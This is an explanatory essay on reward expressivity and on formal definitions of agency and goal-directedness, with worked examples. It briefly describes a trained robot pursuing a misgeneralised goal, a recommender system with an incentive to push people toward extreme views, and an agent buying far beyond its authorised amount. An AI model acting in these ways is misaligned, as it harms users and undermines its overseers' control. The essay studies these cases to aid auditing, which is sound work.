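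Some ordinary goals break the fifth axiom. Suppose a robot takes one glove from each of two boxes and should end up with a left and a right glove. Taking a left glove second must earn more reward than taking a right one if the first glove was right, and less if the first was left. No Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, can meet both conditions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by David Abel and colleagues, proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, and gives efficient methods for deciding whether a task is one of them. A Markov reward can express the glove task if the robot's second observation includes the glove it already has.

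Other goals break the independence axiom. A taxi company wants to earn as much as possible, as long as the average safety score isn't negative:

| Option | Earnings | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 10 | −1 |
| Slow route | 4 | 0 |
| Stay in the depot | 0 | 1 |

The company prefers the slow route because the fast one isn't safe enough. But if the taxi stays in the depot half the time, the fast route gives average earnings of 5 and a safety score of 0, while the slow route earns only 2, so the company now prefers the fast route. Bowling and colleagues accept that goals with this type of constraint can fall outside the hypothesis. The company's rule is common, and someone who wants to keep it has a good reason to reject the axiom for this problem, although one could call the company irrational.

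### Training rewards and trained systems

The axioms apply to whoever has the goal, which need not be the system that learns. Bowling and colleagues separately treat the case in which a designer has the preferences and sends the learner a reward that expresses them. In that case, their theorem implies that a suitable reward exists, but not that the trained system will have the designer's preferences.

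Suppose a designer rewards a robot for reaching the exit of a building, and the exit door is green in every building used for training. The robot's behavior in training is consistent with both "reach the exit" and "reach a green door". These goals lead to different behavior in a building with a red exit door and a green cupboard door. The robot may no longer be receiving any reward by then, so if it heads for the cupboard, the utility function that describes its behavior differs from the reward used to train it.

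Companies often train language models with a reward model, a separate program that scores answers as human raters would. Mazeika and colleagues similarly warn that these scores, though a kind of utility for guiding the text, should not be confused with the language model's own values.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace one model's utilities by training it on example answers rather than with a reward. They had a larger model play citizens with profiles drawn from American census data and vote on pairs of outcomes, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the votes. On pairs it had not seen in training, its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. On open questions like the one about the museum fire, the share of its answers with the highest fitted utility fell from 36.6% to 30.0%, so predictions based on the new utilities would have been wrong for 70% of those answers.

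## Defining agency for artificial systems

Some utility function over histories fits even a broken clock's behaviour, so finding one that fits a system doesn't show that the system is pursuing anything. To distinguish systems with goals from those without, we need a definition of "agent" that excludes some systems.

Interpretationists attribute goals and beliefs to a system wherever doing so is useful for prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win. Assuming that a falling stone wants to reach the ground is less useful, because it doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola.

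Researchers have made this idea precise in at least three ways. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare how well goals and mechanical rules explain a system's behaviour. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ask whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much a goal helps predict what a system does.

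| Definition | Input | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A record of behaviour, and prior weights for many goals and many rules | Likelihood of the behaviour under the goals and under the rules | Probability that the system is an agent |
| Kenton and colleagues | Experiments that change how variables affect one another | Which changes alter the system's policy | A diagram of agents, decisions and goals |
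| MacDermott and colleagues | A policy, a model of its surroundings, and one or more utility functions | Improvement in prediction over random guessing | A degree of goal-directedness |

### Agents and devices

For Orseau and colleagues, a device follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer doesn't know which rule or goal to expect, so Orseau and colleagues average the likelihood of the behaviour over many rules, and separately over many goals. They give the two kinds of explanation equal prior probability. By Bayes's theorem,

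P(agent | behaviour) = L(agents) / (L(agents) + L(devices))

where L is the average likelihood. If the behaviour has a likelihood of 0.02 under agents and 0.005 under devices, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.02 / 0.025 = 0.8.

One test of this definition used a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons, while the devices reacted only to the cell ahead and their own last move. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its path was over 900 times as likely for an agent as for a device. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was hundreds of millions of times as likely for a device as for an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because a device would hardly ever get there.

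The result depends on which agents the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then went to another. Treating the triangle as a device explained this path better than treating it as an agent with a single fixed goal, but treating it as an agent that occasionally switches goals explained the path far better still. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective.

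The choice of devices matters too. In the most general version, every rule that a computer can follow is a possible device, and a rule that takes n bits to write down has a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. One such rule, which takes c bits, is a program that plans and acts for any goal it receives. The likelihood under devices is therefore never less than about 2⁻ᶜ times the likelihood under agents, so the evidence that something is an agent has an upper limit, however long one watches.

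### Changing the effects of actions

Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world differently. They object that a method based on what a system actually does may mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because it is perfectly suited to stopping the water. Under their definition, the rock is not an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

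In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Because of ice, the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose, and otherwise ends up on the other side. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Suppose experimenters now change the ice so that the mouse has only a 0.25 probability of ending up on the side it chose. Choosing right then succeeds with probability 0.3, and choosing left with probability 0.7. A mouse that learns about the new ice and starts choosing left passes the test.

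Further experiments distinguish goals from means. If the experimenters make the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it lands, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice. Its position was therefore only a means to the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such experiments to label variables as decisions, goals or neither. They prove it correct under several assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change. Few real learners do, so a negative result may mean only that the system failed to notice the change or to work out a better policy.

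MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, raise another problem. The algorithm requires someone to mark certain variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms", but no definition determines which variables qualify. The algorithm finds an agent in a model of the mouse that includes mechanism variables but not in one that omits them, even though the two models represent essentially the same situation.

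### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues start with a utility function and consider every average level of utility that a system could reach. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it but is otherwise as random as possible. This gives a range of predictions, from a clumsy pursuer of the goal to a perfect one. The system's score is the average of

ln(probability that the policy gave to the action taken) − ln(1 / number of possible actions)

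for the policy that makes this average highest. Scores for successive decisions add up.

Suppose a mouse can see whether cheese is on the left or the right, and walks towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives walking towards the cheese a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the probability predicted for the mouse's action is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

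Replacing the utility function u with a·u + b doesn't change the score, as a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale requires. The score stays the same even when a is negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and suggest an optional minus sign to distinguish pursuit from avoidance.

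If the goal is unknown, one can take the highest score over a class of utility functions. But if these functions can reward the system's own actions, as in Shah's construction, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little.

### A thermostat and two chess programs

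A simple thermostat turns the heating on when a room is below 20 degrees and off when it is above. Orseau and colleagues place it "on the knife edge". The rule "if it is below 20, heat" and the goal "keep the room near 20" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour, so the probability that the thermostat is an agent is close to 1/2.

Kenton and colleagues imagine changing the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat isn't an agent, because it would still turn the heater on when the room is cold. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent.

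To apply MacDermott's measure, suppose the utility is 1 if the temperature moves towards 20 degrees and 0 if it moves away. The thermostat always chooses the better of its two actions, so it gets the highest possible score, ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per decision.

Whether a chess program counts as an agent can depend on how it finds its moves. Some neural networks go straight from a position to a move without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues discuss one that plays the board game Go, part of the program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A strong chess network would count as an agent for the same reason. But if checkmating the opponent suddenly meant losing, a network that had finished its training would keep giving checkmate. It therefore fails Kenton's test, although the network together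 with its training process passes.

Another chess program might work out possible continuations from a table of the rules. If someone enters the new rule in the table, the program immediately starts to avoid giving checkmate, so it passes Kenton's test by itself.

| System | Probability of "agent" (Orseau) | Would adapt (Kenton) | Goal-directedness (MacDermott) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | About 1/2 | Only together with its designers | 0.69 per decision, the maximum |
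| Chess network | Close to 1 | Only together with its training | Up to 3.4 for a choice among 30 moves |
| Chess program that looks ahead | Close to 1 | Yes, if it receives the new rules | The same, if it plays the same moves |

The 3.4 is ln 30, the score for always finding the only winning move among 30 moves. Computing the score for whole games would be far harder, and MacDermott and colleagues expect their method to be impractical for many large problems.

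The disagreement about the thermostat is no reason to reject any of the definitions, because each relies on a different true statement. "Keep the room near 20" predicts the thermostat's behaviour perfectly, is no simpler than a mechanical rule, and stops being a good prediction once someone changes the heater.

### Does agency depend on a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making several choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from a common account with four conditions, and argue that each requires a choice:

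- An agent has a boundary. But a person feeling the way with a stick may or may not include the stick, and the boundary of a learning program can include or leave out its random number generator.
- It is the source of its own actions. Kenton's algorithm may find an agent with one set of variables and none with another, as Kenton and colleagues themselves point out.
- It has a goal. But some goal fits even a broken thermostat, so one needs a principle for excluding trivial goals.
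- It adapts to what it perceives. The working thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts, but not if only a change in its rule does.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame to later work. The argument makes it hard to believe that agency can be measured without making any choices. However, its conclusion is only that some systems are agents in one frame and not in another, which doesn't imply that this is true of every system. A woman planning a journey is probably an agent in any frame that someone would seriously use, with or without her stick.

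Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. Speed depends on a frame too, but a driver has good reason to measure hers relative to the road. Similarly, the purpose of an explication can give a reason to prefer one boundary or one set of variables. Abel and colleagues partly allow for this when they suggest choosing frames by how well the frames predict or explain.

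Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so random movement achieves as much as the best strategy. They doubt that MacDermott's measure can handle this case. But when every policy has the same expected utility, the only policy in MacDermott's range of predictions is random guessing, so every mouse scores 0, which seems right.

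Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. Trying to win a tennis match and trying to win it by a certain margin may lead to the same shots. One of MacDermott's own experiments has this problem. A simulated system moved through a grid with a cliff and, in one version, was rewarded for reaching a goal region four squares long. The best policy always went to the nearest goal squares. It scored 18.9 for the reward it optimized, but 35.4 for a utility function fitted to its behaviour. The measure therefore gave a higher score to a narrower goal than to the one the policy was designed for.

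Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice whose best moves depend on each other, which makes the calculation grow exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a serious practical difficulty, but a quantity can exist even if calculating it would take too long, and they concede that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

### Markov blankets and the free energy principle

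One way to draw an agent's boundary is with a Markov blanket, a term that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for a statistical condition. A set of variables B is a Markov blanket between internal variables I and external variables E if

P(I and E, given B) = P(I given B) × P(E given B)

Once B is known, learning about E gives no further information about I.

Suppose a room is cold half the time, and a thermometer reads correctly 90% of the time. The thermometer controls a switch, which also responds correctly 90% of the time. If the room is cold, the switch is on with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and if the room is warm, it is on with probability 0.18. But if we know that the thermometer reads "cold", the switch is on with probability 0.9 whether the room is cold or warm. The thermometer is therefore a Markov blanket between the switch and the room.

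The thermometer is a Markov blanket, but that doesn't make it the boundary of the control system. A mother's genes are a Markov blanket between her child's genes and those of her own mother, and nobody thinks the mother is the child's boundary. As with Kolmogorov's axioms and the stick, many things satisfy the condition but have nothing to do with its intended use.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses Markov blankets in his free energy principle. Roughly, the principle holds that a system that persists has a blanket between itself and its surroundings, and that its internal states behave as if they minimized free energy. Free energy is never lower than −ln p, where p is the probability of what the system senses, so keeping it low means avoiding very surprising inputs.

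Friston also connects internal states with beliefs. When the thermometer reads "cold", the most likely state of the switch is "on", and the probability that the room is cold is 0.9. One can pair this state with this probability and say that the switch, when on, represents a credence of 0.9 that the room is cold. The pairing is mathematically correct, but the word "credence" adds a claim about the switch that the equation doesn't contain.

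In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues criticize treating Markov blankets as boundaries. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are tools for reasoning with a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between a system and its environment. They argue that moving from the first to the second requires philosophical assumptions that aren't part of the mathematics.

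In *The Math is not the Territory* (2021), the philosopher Mel Andrews distinguishes a model's mathematical structure from its construal, which is what its users take the structure to represent. This is the same as the distinction between axioms and bridge principles. Andrews regards the free energy principle as only a structure, and therefore thinks it is a mistake to demand that it be refutable by experiment. Only a model that adds a construal can be right or wrong about a brain or a cell.

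In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022), Maxwell Ramstead, Dalton Sakthivadivel and Friston reply to the charge of confusing a model with reality. They hold that the principle is a way of modelling systems that look as if they are modelling their surroundings, and that using it this way does not involve that confusion. This defence is fair, but it relies on the words "as if". On this reading, the principle gives no reason to think that the switch believes anything, and anyone who wants to attribute beliefs to it needs further criteria.

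### Tests on language-model agents

A language model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it isn't pursuing the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two causes by defining goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities to pursue a goal. It estimates those capabilities from subtasks and compares them with performance on a whole task, which may require the model to gather information, reason carefully or carry out a plan.

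Suppose a model has to estimate the height of a block from measurements with independent errors, typically of 2 centimetres. Averaging 16 measurements would reduce the typical error to 2 / √16 = 0.5 centimetres. If the model can measure and average but stops after one measurement, its error of 2 centimetres reflects a lack of effort towards the goal. MacDermott's measure would not distinguish this from a lack of ability, because it gives a low score to any system that acts almost at random, even one that is doing its best.

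A model may also make little effort because it has another goal, such as finishing quickly, so the test measures its commitment to the goal in the prompt rather than its agency in general.

Other researchers look inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines probes of an agent's internal representations with behavioural tests that change the environment in controlled ways and include tasks with several goals. The combination is sensible because behaviour in one environment can fit several goals, like that of the robot trained in buildings with green exit doors. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score applies only to the situations they observed, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ at the first step.

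Training a probe to detect agency also requires a definition of agency, because someone has to choose the examples. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a study by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, who trained classifiers to distinguish systems trained with sparse rewards from those trained with frequent rewards, and took sparse rewards as a sign of goal-directedness. Such a classifier can identify the type of reward very accurately and still misjudge whether a system is goal-directed.

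### Choosing a definition for a purpose

The definitions of Orseau and MacDermott are the most useful for predicting behaviour in familiar conditions. Someone playing against the chess network should assume that its goal is to win, even though it fails Kenton's test. If the rules are about to change, Kenton's test is the useful one, because it shows that the network will keep playing as before.

Kenton's definition is also the best suited to finding incentives. One of Kenton's examples is a content recommendation system that might nudge people towards extreme views, because such people are easier to predict. Some researchers proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. But designers usually fit such a model to past clicks, which already reflect how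 recommendations changed people's opinions. If people responded differently to recommendations, the fitted model would be different, and so would the system's policy. The system may therefore still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way by Kenton's test.

The choice of variables can hide an incentive. In a common design for learning systems, a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. If only the critic is modelled as an agent, it seems to have an incentive to predict accurately but none to raise the reward. Modelling both parts as agents, or the whole system as one agent, avoids this mistake. An auditor should therefore try more than one way of modelling the system before concluding that an incentive is absent.

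None of the three definitions is suitable for assigning responsibility. In law, agency is a relationship in which one party acts for another, called the principal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality, whereas computer scientists think of agents as tools that extend what people can do. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) also notes that computer scientists define agency differently from lawyers and economists. Economists, in turn, use the word more loosely than lawyers do. They may call a company's directors the agents of its shareholders, although this relationship lacks the defining features of common-law agency.

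If a software agent orders a thousand chairs instead of ten, a court will want to know who authorized it to buy chairs and within what limits. Measuring how well a utility function predicts the agent's purchases does little to answer that. Kenton's test at least draws attention to the people who designed or trained the system. But when a human and a robot share the same goal, the algorithm merges them into a single agent, while a court needs to distinguish them.

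A definition for this purpose would have to include the system's authority. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that software should represent an agent's authority, budget and oversight explicitly. If prompts only imply an agent's authority, and software checks spending limits only after the agent has chosen an action, these habits will become part of standard interfaces and be hard to change later. With an explicit record, the court could look up whether the agent had permission to buy a thousand chairs, and who gave it.
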